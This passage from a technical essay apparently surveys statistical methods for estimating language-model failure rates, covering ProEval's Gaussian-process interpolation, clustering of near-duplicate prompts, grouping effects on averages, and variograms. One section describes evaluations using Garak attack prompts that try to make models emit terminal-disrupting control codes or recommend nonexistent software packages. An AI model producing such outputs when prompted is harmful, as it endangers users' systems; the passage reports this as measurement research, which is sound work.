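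The interpolation depends on the covariance between prompts, which Huang and colleagues obtain in two ways. One way is to embed each prompt's text with a standard OpenAI model and assume that covariance decreases as the distance between embeddings grows. In a variant, they first adjust these raw embeddings with a small neural network trained on earlier test results. I will call the adjusted versions tuned embeddings.

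The other way ignores the text and uses other models' scores on the same prompts. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the score of earlier model *i* on prompt *j*, and *u*ⱼ is the average score on that prompt over *N* earlier models, the covariance between prompts *j* and *l* is

(1/(*N* − 1)) Σ (*y*ᵢⱼ − *u*ⱼ)(*y*ᵢₗ − *u*ₗ), summed over the earlier models

Two prompts are close together on this map if the same models failed on both, even if one is about trains and the other about rugs. The formula is equivalent to assuming that the new model's scores are the average of the earlier models' scores plus a weighted sum of their differences from that average. We can then learn a lot about the new model's other scores from a few test results, because we only have to estimate one weight per earlier model rather than one per prompt.

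### Nine datasets at a 1% budget

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval with 16 models and nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 items each, so a budget of 1% allowed only 7 to 20 tests per dataset. Five datasets contain questions with right answers. In the other four, the model judges whether content is safe, and a failure is a disagreement with human raters. These four therefore measure how well the model judges content, not how often it misbehaves.

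The table shows how far each estimate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate was from its rate on the full dataset, in percentage points. The figures for random sampling are averages over five runs. The others come from single runs because those methods don't choose prompts randomly.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings | Other models' scores | Raw embeddings, new benchmark |
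|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of conversations) | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 | 26.0 |
| DIVE (safety of images) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| ToxicChat (toxic chats) | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
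| MMLU (professional law) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no puzzles) | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 7.1 |

With raw embeddings, the estimate was worse than random sampling on seven of the nine datasets. On StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, the error was 12.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. Using covariance from other models' scores reduced the error to 1.1 points. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate of about 17% on StrategyQA, a random sample would need roughly 500 of the 1,603 questions to get an average error that small.

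The difference probably arises because an embedding represents a question's topic, while failure depends on the question's difficulty. Two problems about apples have similar embeddings even if one takes a single addition and the other takes six steps.

The choice of prompts mattered less than the covariance. When Huang and colleagues picked prompts at random but kept the covariance from other models' scores, the mean error was 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for plain random sampling. Choosing the prompts with the variance rule lowered it to 1.5. When the covariance came from embeddings instead, the rule raised the mean error from 9.2 to 10.6 points for raw embeddings and from 5.6 to 7.3 for tuned ones. The rule uses the covariance to find informative prompts, so if the covariance is wrong, the prompts it picks may not be informative.

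The contrast is usually smaller than it is for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the paper's 140 combinations of a model and a dataset, the average error is 7.5 points for random sampling, 6.9 for tuned embeddings, 5.5 for raw embeddings and 3.8 for other models' scores. Raw embeddings beat random sampling in 94 of the 140 combinations, and other models' scores beat it in 116. For GPT-4o, raw embeddings beat random sampling on eight of nine datasets.

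These results overstate what the text contributes, though, because the version with raw embeddings also starts from the average score of similar models on each prompt. The last column of the table gives the fairest test of a map built from text alone. It simulates a benchmark with no scores from any model, so the starting estimate is 50% for every prompt. In this test, the method did about as well as random sampling overall. It beat random sampling on six of the nine datasets, but its mean error was slightly larger because it did so badly on DICES and StrategyQA.

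Better embeddings may help. In a small comparison on StrategyQA with 50 tests, the error fell from 9.0 points with the weakest of four embedding models to 4.3 with the strongest. But random sampling with 50 tests would have an average error of about 4.2 points.

Huang and colleagues also use the map to look for failures. They consider only prompts where the Gaussian process predicts the model may fail, and test those with the most uncertain predictions. With raw embeddings, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the StrategyQA questions found this way, compared with 17% of those drawn at random. On GSM8K, the figures were 30% and 7%. A map can help with this search even if it estimates averages poorly, since the developer only needs some of the predicted failures to be real. The earlier models' results may also explain part of the success, because questions that were hard for them tend to be hard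 for a new model.

### When other models are a poor guide

ProEval often needed only one or two tests to get within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate. One or two test results contain very little information, so the accuracy must come mostly from the other models' results. The method works well only when the new model resembles its predecessors.

For Gemma 3 12B, a small model, the estimate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Averaged over all the datasets, the estimates for Gemma 3 12B and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo were no better than random sampling. In a separate test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues built the covariance from different pairs of earlier models and found that the error with a bad pair could be 100 times as large as with a good one. *Anchor Points* (2023), an early attempt to predict a model's answers from its correlations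 with other models, also had trouble with unusual models.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues group models by their results on other benchmarks and use only those in the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, they recommend giving no estimate. This protects against a model that is known to be unusual, but less so against one that behaved normally on every earlier benchmark and has a new fault on this one.

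The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased and that its error is bounded, but the proof assumes far more earlier models than tests. The experiments had at most 15 earlier models and 7 to 20 tests, so the proof gives little reassurance here. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could meet the condition by counting the many intermediate versions of a model from training. But those versions are likely to resemble each other, so they may add less information than their number suggests.

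The covariance formula has a more serious consequence for safety testing. If every earlier model passed a prompt, all the departures from the average on that prompt are zero, so its variance and its covariance with every other prompt are also zero. The method then predicts a failure probability of exactly zero, no result on another prompt can change that, and the selection rule gives no reason to test the prompt. A new model could fail on a thousand such prompts without affecting the estimate. This matters little on a mathematics benchmark, where new models mostly fail in familiar ways, but a release decision often depends on behaviour that no earlier model showed.

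### Passes and fails treated as normal readings

ProEval treats each pass or fail as if it were a normally distributed reading of the failure surface, so a predicted probability can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Huang and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off. Normal readings give exact formulas for *S* that are quick to compute. A statistical model designed for binary data has no exact formula for *S*, and they argue that the errors from approximating it may cancel the benefit. When they tried one, its error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for tuned embeddings. They add that finding the best way to use such models would take more work.

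The advantage of the normal treatment is that the developer can average the predictions directly, without converting log-odds into probabilities. The treatment is less of a problem when failures are fairly common, as they are in these datasets. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, a 1% budget would nearly always return only passes, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the starting values.

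*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts a Gaussian process on the log-odds of success when training models on mathematics problems. During training, a model attempts each problem several times, and it learns little from problems it always or never solves. The method therefore predicts the success rate on each problem from its embedding and from recent results on other problems, and allocates more attempts to problems whose outcome is uncertain. Over 55 training steps with two models, its predictions had smaller errors than those of a moving average or a linear regression.

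This is encouraging for maps built from text, but the task is easier than evaluating a new model. The method can keep the latest observed success rate for a problem it has already tried and use the embeddings only to update the others. Nguyen and colleagues also convert the average log-odds directly into a probability. This understates rare failure rates but does little harm when the aim is to divide attempts among problems.

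### Clusters of near-duplicate prompts

A developer can use a map to find groups of near-duplicate prompts, without interpolating smoothly across it. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, first posted in October 2025 by Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, does this with embeddings. Such groups are common in tests of attacks, because testers often write many variations on an attack that works.

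The method groups the prompts with the most similar embeddings and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same probability of success. It tries many possible numbers of clusters and gives more weight to those that fit the test results. The overall success rate is the average of the clusters' success rates, with each cluster counting equally.

The experiments applied this method to four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses. One set tries to make a model produce control codes that could disrupt a computer terminal, and another tries to make it recommend software packages that do not exist. Each prompt was run 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and the method was used to predict the results for prompts left out of the analysis. Clustering reduced the average error by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the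 clusters. Counting shared words worked about as well as a neural embedding.

The left-out prompts resembled others in the data because the researchers gave each part of the split a similar mix of the clusters people identified. The findings therefore support using results from some variations of an attack to estimate results for others, but they don't show that this works for a new kind of attack. Both models are also small and old, so the findings may not carry over to current systems.

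Llewellyn and colleagues define the effective sample size as the number of clusters. By this measure, treating all prompts as independent overstated the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The definition follows from their assumption that prompts in a cluster share one success probability, and it gives the lowest reasonable answer. The usual formula from survey research, for *n* prompts in clusters of *m*, is

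effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for prompts in the same cluster, here between their success rates. Suppose 60 prompts form 12 clusters of five. If ρ = 1, the sample is worth 12 independent prompts, which is the number of clusters. If ρ = 0.5 it is worth 20, and if ρ = 0 it is worth the full 60. A developer therefore has to know how similar the success rates are within clusters, as well as how many clusters there are.

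The intervals in the paper are mostly narrower than the conventional ones, although a smaller effective sample might be expected to widen them. For Mamba and the terminal codes, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate is 22% to 40% with the conventional method and 24% to 28% with clustering. The narrower interval accounts for randomness between runs and uncertainty about the number of clusters, but not for the chance that testers could have written different attacks. It therefore applies to this collection of clusters, not to attacks of this kind in general.

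Giving every cluster the same weight also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a test has nine versions of one attack, each of which succeeds 60% of the time, and one different attack that succeeds 10% of the time. The average over prompts is 55%, and the average over the two clusters is 35%. These are different quantities, so the second is not a more accurate estimate of the first. In the terminal-code test, equal weighting lowered the average for Mamba from 31% to 26% with clusters found by embedding, and to 20% with clusters drawn by people.

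Neither average is the failure rate in real use. To estimate that rate, the developer would have to poststratify, weighting each cluster's failure rate by its share of real attacks. The result would depend on where the clustering method puts the boundaries between clusters.

### Which kind of map has worked

Maps built from other models' scores have predicted results on untested prompts better than maps built from text, provided there are enough earlier models and the new one resembles them. Text has been more useful for spotting near-duplicates and for spreading tests over a wide range of prompts.

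Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show in *Coresets Before Score Sets* how the number of earlier models affects the choice. They looked for small sets of prompts that would reproduce the scores of 18 models on 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 prompts. Their method chooses prompts so that every prompt in the full collection has a close neighbour in the small set. It then takes ordinary averages within and across benchmarks, so it uses the map to choose which prompts to run but not to interpolate.

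With 80 prompts, the average error in a model's overall score was 5.0% of the score with text embeddings, compared with 8.4% for a random choice of prompts. With locations learned from the models' scores instead, it was 14.1%. The paper attributes this to the small number of models, because the learned locations changed considerably depending on which models were used. Even with the same text embeddings, the error was 13.9% for another common way of spreading out the prompts, which repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen.

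With thousands of models, the scores become much more reliable. Yao and colleagues also used the results of 5,451 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They estimated the covariance between subjects from 70% of the models, then predicted the remaining models' scores with the standard formula for jointly normal quantities, which also underlies block prediction. Results on four subjects explained about 92% of the variation in the other 53. The spatial method clearly succeeded here, but the units were whole subjects rather than prompts, and averaging over a subject removes much of the noise.

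Using other models' scores does not always improve an estimate. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that use them with random sampling on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, random sampling had an average error of 3.5 points over sample sizes from 2% to 50%, while the earlier methods' average errors ranged from 3.2 to 21.0 points. Random sampling usually does well but is occasionally far off. Models tend to fail on the same items, so a sample that is easy for one model is easy for nearly all of them, and testing more models doesn't average out the error.

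Ling and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing many random samples and keeping the one on which a few already-tested models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. This lowered the average error on text benchmarks from 3.5 to 2.9 points. The gain is modest, but the estimate is still a simple average of the new model's own results, so it is little worse than one from an ordinary random sample even if the new model is unlike the others. ProEval's estimate can be wrong by 30 points in that case.

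A map built from scores also needs earlier models to have answered the same prompts, and it can't place a prompt that no model has answered. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement by comparing embeddings of the models' answers, so its method can learn from models that answered different questions. That could help with real traffic, where few prompts repeat exactly.

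A developer who replayed the same sample of conversations with every new release would gradually build the table of scores that ProEval needs, with weights that match real use. The table would help most with common faults. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the earlier models would all have passed nearly every conversation, so the map would contain almost no information about where the next failure will be.

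## Fourth view: do not reduce the evidence to one number

Sampling, pooling and mapping all end with a single failure rate for the deployment. Proponents of the profile view object to this, arguing that the rate depends on how the evaluator grouped the tests, that it hides facts people need before they can rely on the model, and that for some uses no test results support it.

### How the grouping changes the result

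The same data about individuals can give different results when a researcher adds them up over different areas. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Results can change because the areas change in size, such as from counties to states (the scale effect), or because the borders move while the size stays the same (the zoning effect).

*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) illustrates this with the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote in the 2020 US presidential election. Across congressional districts, the correlation is nearly 1 in Minnesota and Louisiana and nearly −1 in Idaho. Idaho is a weak example because it has only two districts, and a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1. But the pattern also changed with other areas, such as counties and school districts. In one of the paper's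 simulations, moving the borders of square areas on a grid changed whether a relationship was statistically significant in 28 of 80 comparisons.

These effects are strongest for relationships between variables. An average also changes with the grouping if every group gets the same weight, as is common in benchmark scoring. Suppose testers run two models on 800 summarising prompts, 100 booking prompts and 100 coding prompts. Model X fails on 5% of the summarising prompts, long or short, and on 20% of the others. Model Y fails on 11% of each kind.

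| Units that get equal weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | 8% | 11% |
| Three groups: summarising, booking, coding | 15% | 11% |
| Three groups: short summaries, long summaries, booking and coding together | 10% | 11% |
| Ten groups of 100 prompts, eight of them for summarising | 8% | 11% |

Model X looks better when every prompt has equal weight, but worse when every task has equal weight. Moving the boundaries between the three groups reverses the ranking again, which is a zoning effect. Splitting the summarising prompts into eight smaller groups also reverses it, which is a scale effect.

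The same thing can happen with real benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their method, even though no answer had changed.

Weights can matter a lot when models have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and compares 15 models on a selection of them. In English, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), none of eight Claude models made the top 20 of an overall ranking, but three were in the top five for one category of prompts.

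### What a total hides

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a fact about individuals from a fact about their group, as in the earlier example of immigrants and illiteracy in the 1930 census. An evaluator makes this mistake by treating a benchmark average as the failure probability of each prompt. A 5% failure rate could mean that every prompt fails one time in twenty, in which case a user can try again. It could also mean that 5% of prompts fail every time, so a user who needs one of them every day gets a bad answer every day.

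*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measures how much results on single questions can change while the average stays almost the same. Eight models were given up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a long passage of meaningless made-up words. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the passage lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on average and by 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. For Mistral Large 3 on graduate-level science questions, it lowered accuracy by 3 points on average and by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth.

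The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so an evaluator could not have used earlier models' results to predict which questions would change for a new one.

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) summarises these data across all 32 combinations of a model and a benchmark. The median net change in accuracy was 0.68 percentage points. The median item-level change, in which rises and falls on different questions do not cancel, was 6.78 percentage points. Reynolds cautions that the 32 combinations share models and questions, so they are not independent findings.

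Chance accounts for part of the larger figure. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average even if nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate and subtract this chance variation, and their median corrected figure is about 4 points. Reynolds's figure appears to be uncorrected. Even so, the typical item-level change is about six times the net change.

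Measures of change can miss failures that the added text does not cause. Reynolds imagines a test in which ten prompts out of 100 go badly both with and without the added text. Every measure of change is zero, but a user would still want to know about those ten prompts.

Pooled results can hide harm in safety tests too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one characteristic makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

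### Why separate findings may not form a chain

Reynolds's main subject is projectibility, or whether results on observed cases justify a particular conclusion about unobserved ones. A claim about a product often needs several inferences in a row, for example from benchmark scores to the quality of drafts, then from the quality of drafts to the quality of work that people have reviewed. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the whole chain.

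The first study's conclusion may not match the second study's starting point. To check this, Reynolds compares the system, cases, conditions, outcome and time period in each study's conclusion with those the next study starts from. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Neither study looked for missing cases. If the tool leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search for omissions, a fifth of the final memos are defective, although both findings are true.

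In a similar real case, sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. As Reynolds recounts, a later preregistered evaluation of tools from two major companies found hallucinations in answers to more than 17% of queries.

The combined prediction can also be wrong when the two studies match in every respect. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* whether its draft has a defect, and *Z* whether a defect remains after review. The correct prediction is

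P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) P(*D* | *B*), summed over the possible values of *D*

A study of reviewers that pools drafts from all systems estimates P(*Z* | *D*) instead of P(*Z* | *D*, *B*). The two can differ if some systems make errors that are harder to spot. Suppose two systems write 1,000 drafts each. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 100 defective drafts and the other 400, and reviewers catch 90% of the 500 defects. Applying that 90% to both systems gives predicted final defect rates of 1% and 4%. But if the first system's errors are subtle, reviewers may have caught only 50 of its 100 defects and all 400 of the other's. The true rates are then 5% and 0%, so the prediction ranks the systems in the wrong order.

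This argument supports keeping details, but it doesn't rule out all averages. If the reviewer study recorded which system wrote each draft, an analyst could estimate P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) and get the right answer. A firm could also avoid the chain by sampling its own final memos, as the sampling view recommends.

### Estimates for uses without data

Statistical models produce an estimate even when no test result is relevant to the target. In the pooling formula (κ*m* + *s*)/(κ + *n*), a group with no runs gets the estimate *m*, the average of the other groups. In spatial prediction, a block whose covariance with every reading is close to zero keeps its prior mean and variance.

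Suppose a model gains the ability to make bank transfers, and all its tests so far involved answering questions, on which it failed 1% of the time. A pooled estimate for transfers would also be 1%. If the true rate were 30% and transfers made up 2% of use, the overall failure rate would be 1.6% instead of 1%, and transfers would cause more than a third of the failures. Someone who saw only the overall estimate would not know that the figure for transfers was an assumption.

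Records from systems already in use also have gaps. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* discusses California's reports on self-driving car tests, which count the times the automated system disengaged. Under the older rules, these reports left out some driving outside California, on private roads and in simulation. Companies also chose their own routes and vehicles, so a low count could reflect easy conditions. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", which states the outcome, exposure, conditions, data source and comparison behind a claim before anyone interprets the data.

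Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, go further and give no score where there is too little data. They tried this on 72 combinations of 24 components and three levels of demand, in a simulation of a system whose own decisions determine which situations it encounters. A combination qualified for a score only if at least 14 of 15 batches of data each contained at least 12 relevant observations. Seventeen combinations failed this test, and Zhu and Chang report these failures as results, because scoring those combinations would have depended on "unverified extrapolation".

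Their simulation also shows how a pooled rate can mislead. A monitor for changing conditions raised an alarm in 29 of 45 batches that contained no planted fault, which looks like a false-alarm rate of 64%. But all 29 alarms came from the two levels of demand that differed from the monitor's reference data, and none from the 15 batches at the matching level, so the monitor was probably detecting real changes in demand. Zhu and Chang do not offer their thresholds as a general standard.

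### A stated target fixes the weights

Defenders of a single estimate can answer the grouping problem by defining the target before looking at the results. In the earlier example, let *w* be the share of real use that involves booking or coding. Model X then fails (5 + 15*w*)% of the time and Model Y fails 11% of the time, so Model X is better if *w* is below 0.4. The evaluator can group the prompts in any way without changing this answer, as long as each prompt keeps its weight. Poststratification follows the same principle when it weights groups by their share of use.

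Lee and colleagues likewise recommend using theory to justify the choice of unit. If researchers think that political control of a municipality affects its homicide rate, for example, the municipality is the right unit. They think that showing a result holds with one alternative set of borders is a weaker defence, because the result might fail with another.

Rankings often survive a change of weights. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, reanalysed the results of 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU under three weightings. The order of all 15 models was the same each time, although their scores changed. These are the scores of the top two:

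| Weighting | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each subject | 79.69% | 69.87% |
| In proportion to the number of questions | 79.55% | 68.90% |
| Double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects | 77.62% | 67.11% |

Llama did better than Mixtral in all 57 subjects, so no weighting of the subjects could have reversed their order. Models X and Y can change places because each is better at something. Hait also notes that the three weightings are close variants of one benchmark's mix, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes in use.

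The change in scores could still affect a release decision. The leading model's error rate was 20.3% with equal weights and 22.4% with more weight on science. A developer with a limit of 21% would accept the model in the first case and reject it in the second.

Two other benchmarks give similar evidence on rankings. *GENEB* (2026), which compares 40 models of genetic data, reports a correlation of 0.988 between the rankings produced by averaging over tasks and over task categories. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, the ranking was the same whether or not prompts were weighted by their points. But GPT-5.6, which had the highest median score at 61.5%, also had the worst result on any single prompt, at −44.8%. A stable ranking therefore does not rule out severe failures on particular prompts.

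### Profiles and the decisions based on them

A developer can report a separate estimate for each use instead of a total. Reynolds illustrates this with invented data about a law firm that wants to use AI to draft memos on two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employer must give. Lawyers review every draft, and the firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3% in the final memos. Some tests add irrelevant cases to the search results to see whether they mislead the tool.

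| Use | Defective memos | 95% bound on the rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Rejected |
| Notice periods, irrelevant cases added | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Rejected |
| Any later version of the tool | no data | none | Unresolved |

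Suppose 90% of the firm's requests concerned termination clauses. The average defect rate without added cases would be 1.35%, well within the limit, and the firm might approve the tool for notice periods too, even though 9% of those memos were defective. With the profile, it could approve the tool for termination clauses only. Reynolds uses the term compensability for the question of whether good results in one area may make up for bad results in another.

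Profiles need more data, though. If a developer divides a fixed number of runs equally among *J* groups, the standard error for each group is about √*J* times as large as it would be with all the runs. Hait shows that the overall interval is also wider if the developer gets it by adding up group intervals that are required to hold all at once. In a simplified case with equal groups, it is at least √*J* times as wide as an interval from pooled data, which is at least 7.5 times as wide for 57 subjects.

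Testing many uses separately also creates more chances for error. Suppose a developer tests 20 uses whose true failure rates are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

With a profile, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, at least for each use, and that takes a rule for weighing the estimates. If the developer publishes the profile without a rule, readers will apply their own weights, probably without stating them. The law firm can make decisions from its profile only because it set its 3% limit in advance.

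Summaries can also contain useful information. Ho and colleagues' capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of tasks that models could complete, where length is the time the tasks take people. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. The capability number was less accurate for models with unusual strengths. For example, Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

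A developer can also publish a total with a measure of the variation it does not show. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes Harmony, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread across the parts of a benchmark. When Harmony is low, the average may overstate how broadly competent the model is.

### Measuring how well the units fit

The risk of converting results from one set of units to another depends on how well the two sets fit together. Zhukov, Byers and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Data Across Misaligned Spatial Units*, propose two measures that researchers can calculate before they convert anything. Let *a*ᵢ be the size of source unit *i*, for which there are data, and *a*ᵢⱼ the size of its overlap with target unit *j*. With *N* source units, relative nesting is

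RN = (1/*N*) Σ Σ (*a*ᵢⱼ / *a*ᵢ)², summed over all source and target units

It equals 1 if every source unit lies inside a single target unit, and it falls towards 0 as the source units are split among more targets. The second measure, relative scale (RS), is the share of overlaps in which the source unit is smaller than the target unit. A value of 1 means adding up small units, and 0 means breaking up large ones. The values for electoral maps of the US state of Georgia were as follows.

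| Source units | Target units | Relative nesting | Relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting precincts | Congressional districts | 0.98 | 1 |
| Voting precincts | Cells of a regular grid | 0.92 | 1 |
| Congressional districts | Cells of a regular grid | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Districts or grid cells | Voting precincts | 0.01–0.05 | 0 |

Zhukov and colleagues then used about a dozen methods to convert simulated data from one random map to another. For quantities such as temperature, the median error was 1.02 in the tenth of cases with the least nesting, 0.63 in the middle tenth and 0.35 in the tenth with the most. No method was best in every case. On the Georgia data, assigning each source unit to the target unit it overlapped most had a median error of 0.22 or less, compared with 0.43 for a form of block prediction that also used other data, such as population. A more elaborate statistical model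 therefore does not make up for source and target units that fit together poorly.

An evaluator could calculate the same measures with benchmarks as source units, kinds of use as target units, and numbers of prompts as sizes. Suppose one benchmark contains only medical questions, another is half coding and half writing, and a third covers four kinds of use equally. Their contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so relative nesting is 0.58. If a model fails on 10% of the second benchmark, its failure rate could be 20% on coding and zero on writing, or the reverse.

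*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65.1% of the English questions it examined fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects, so a benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to nesting. Results for each prompt would solve this problem, because each prompt could then be its own source unit. If each prompt belongs to one kind of use, relative nesting is 1 and the evaluator only has to add up small units. This is a practical argument for the proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that evaluators publish results for each item alongside the total, wherever law and ethics allow.

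To calculate relative scale, the evaluator would need to measure benchmarks and kinds of use in the same units, such as shares of one large collection of prompts. Relative scale would be near 0 when the evaluator uses one broad benchmark score to estimate failures on a narrow kind of request, and near 1 when they combine results on single prompts into an estimate for a month of traffic.

These measures predict errors for maps, but whether they would do so in AI evaluation is untested. They also ignore any part of the target that no source unit overlaps. For example, a set of purely medical benchmarks would have a relative nesting of 1, even though it provides no information about coding. An evaluator would therefore also have to report coverage, which is the share of real use that falls in categories with enough test results to support an estimate.

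## Do similar prompts fail at similar rates?

The mapping view depends on smoothness, the assumption that nearby prompts have similar failure rates. Spatial statisticians check this kind of assumption with a variogram, a curve that shows how much the values at two points differ depending on the distance between them.

### The variogram

Let *p*(*s*) be the failure rate on prompt *s*. The variogram at distance *d* is half the average squared difference between the failure rates of two prompts that far apart:

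γ(*d*) = ½ × average of (*p*(*s*) − *p*(*t*))², over all pairs of prompts *s* and *t* at distance *d*

In practice, an evaluator sorts the pairs into bins by distance and takes the average in each bin. If failure rates are smooth, the curve starts low and rises with distance. It levels off once the prompts are too far apart to be related, at a height called the sill, which equals the total variance between prompts. A common formula for such a curve is

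γ(*d*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁(1 − exp(−*d*/*a*))

Here *c*₀ is the nugget, the height at which the curve starts, *c*₁ is the variance of the smooth part, and *c*₀ + *c*₁ is the sill. The range *a* describes how far similarity extends. The correlation in the smooth part falls to 37% at distance *a* and to 5% at 3*a*. Without a nugget, this is the variogram of the covariance function that Gelfand and colleagues used for Atlanta, with *a* = 1/φ.

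*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. For each of three tasks, it measured the accuracy that 58 to 96 system prompts produced and the distance between the prompts' embeddings. The range was 0.17 for writing financial formulas, 0.18 for operating apps and 0.66 for labelling financial terms, so similarity in accuracy extended almost four times as far on the last task as on the other two.

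This is evidence of some smoothness, but each accuracy is an average over 90 to 1,000 test items, which hides what happens on single items. The system prompts also came from a search that kept only the best ones. The paper doesn't list the fitted nuggets, which would show how much the accuracy of nearly identical prompts differed.

### Run noise and the nugget

Zhu and colleagues describe the nugget as measurement noise, as does *Fréchet Kriging for Metric Space-Valued Spatial Data* (2026) for the simplest case. For prompts, noise from running each prompt only a few times raises the start of the curve, and so does a real difference in failure rate between nearly identical prompts, which more runs would not remove. An evaluator needs to separate the two.

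If an evaluator runs a prompt *m* times, the observed failure rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, where *p* is the true rate. This noise raises the variogram at every distance. To remove it, the evaluator can calculate *q*(1 − *q*)/(*m* − 1) for each prompt, where *q* is the observed rate, and subtract the average from the variogram. In the example below, each prompt has ten runs.

| Pairs of prompts | Failures out of 10 | Half the average squared difference | Run noise | Remainder |
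|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one request | 1 and 3; 0 and 2; 4 and 2 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Same topic | 1 and 5; 0 and 3; 2 and 6 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| Different topics | 0 and 6; 1 and 7; 4 and 0 | 0.147 | 0.014 | 0.132 |

In the first row, the observed rates differ by 20 percentage points in every pair, but run noise accounts for most of this. If the same rates had come from 1,000 runs per prompt, the noise would be about 0.0001, and nearly all of the 0.020 would be a real nugget. (A real analysis would need far more than three pairs per row.)

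With one run per prompt, the evaluator can't make this correction. Suppose every prompt fails on half of its runs. Single runs on two prompts will then disagree half the time, which gives a variogram of 0.25 at every distance. The evaluator would get the same value at long distances if half the prompts always failed and the other half never did. Run noise can be large in practice. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in its results to repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt.

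Many studies avoid random variation between runs by setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always chooses the most likely next word. Each prompt then nearly always gives the same answer, so its failure rate is either 0% or 100%. But a rewording that raises the failure probability at normal settings from 45% to 55% might change a pass to a fail at temperature 0, just as a rise from 5% to 95% might. These studies can therefore find many changed results even if similar prompts have fairly similar failure probabilities at normal settings.

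### What a large nugget does

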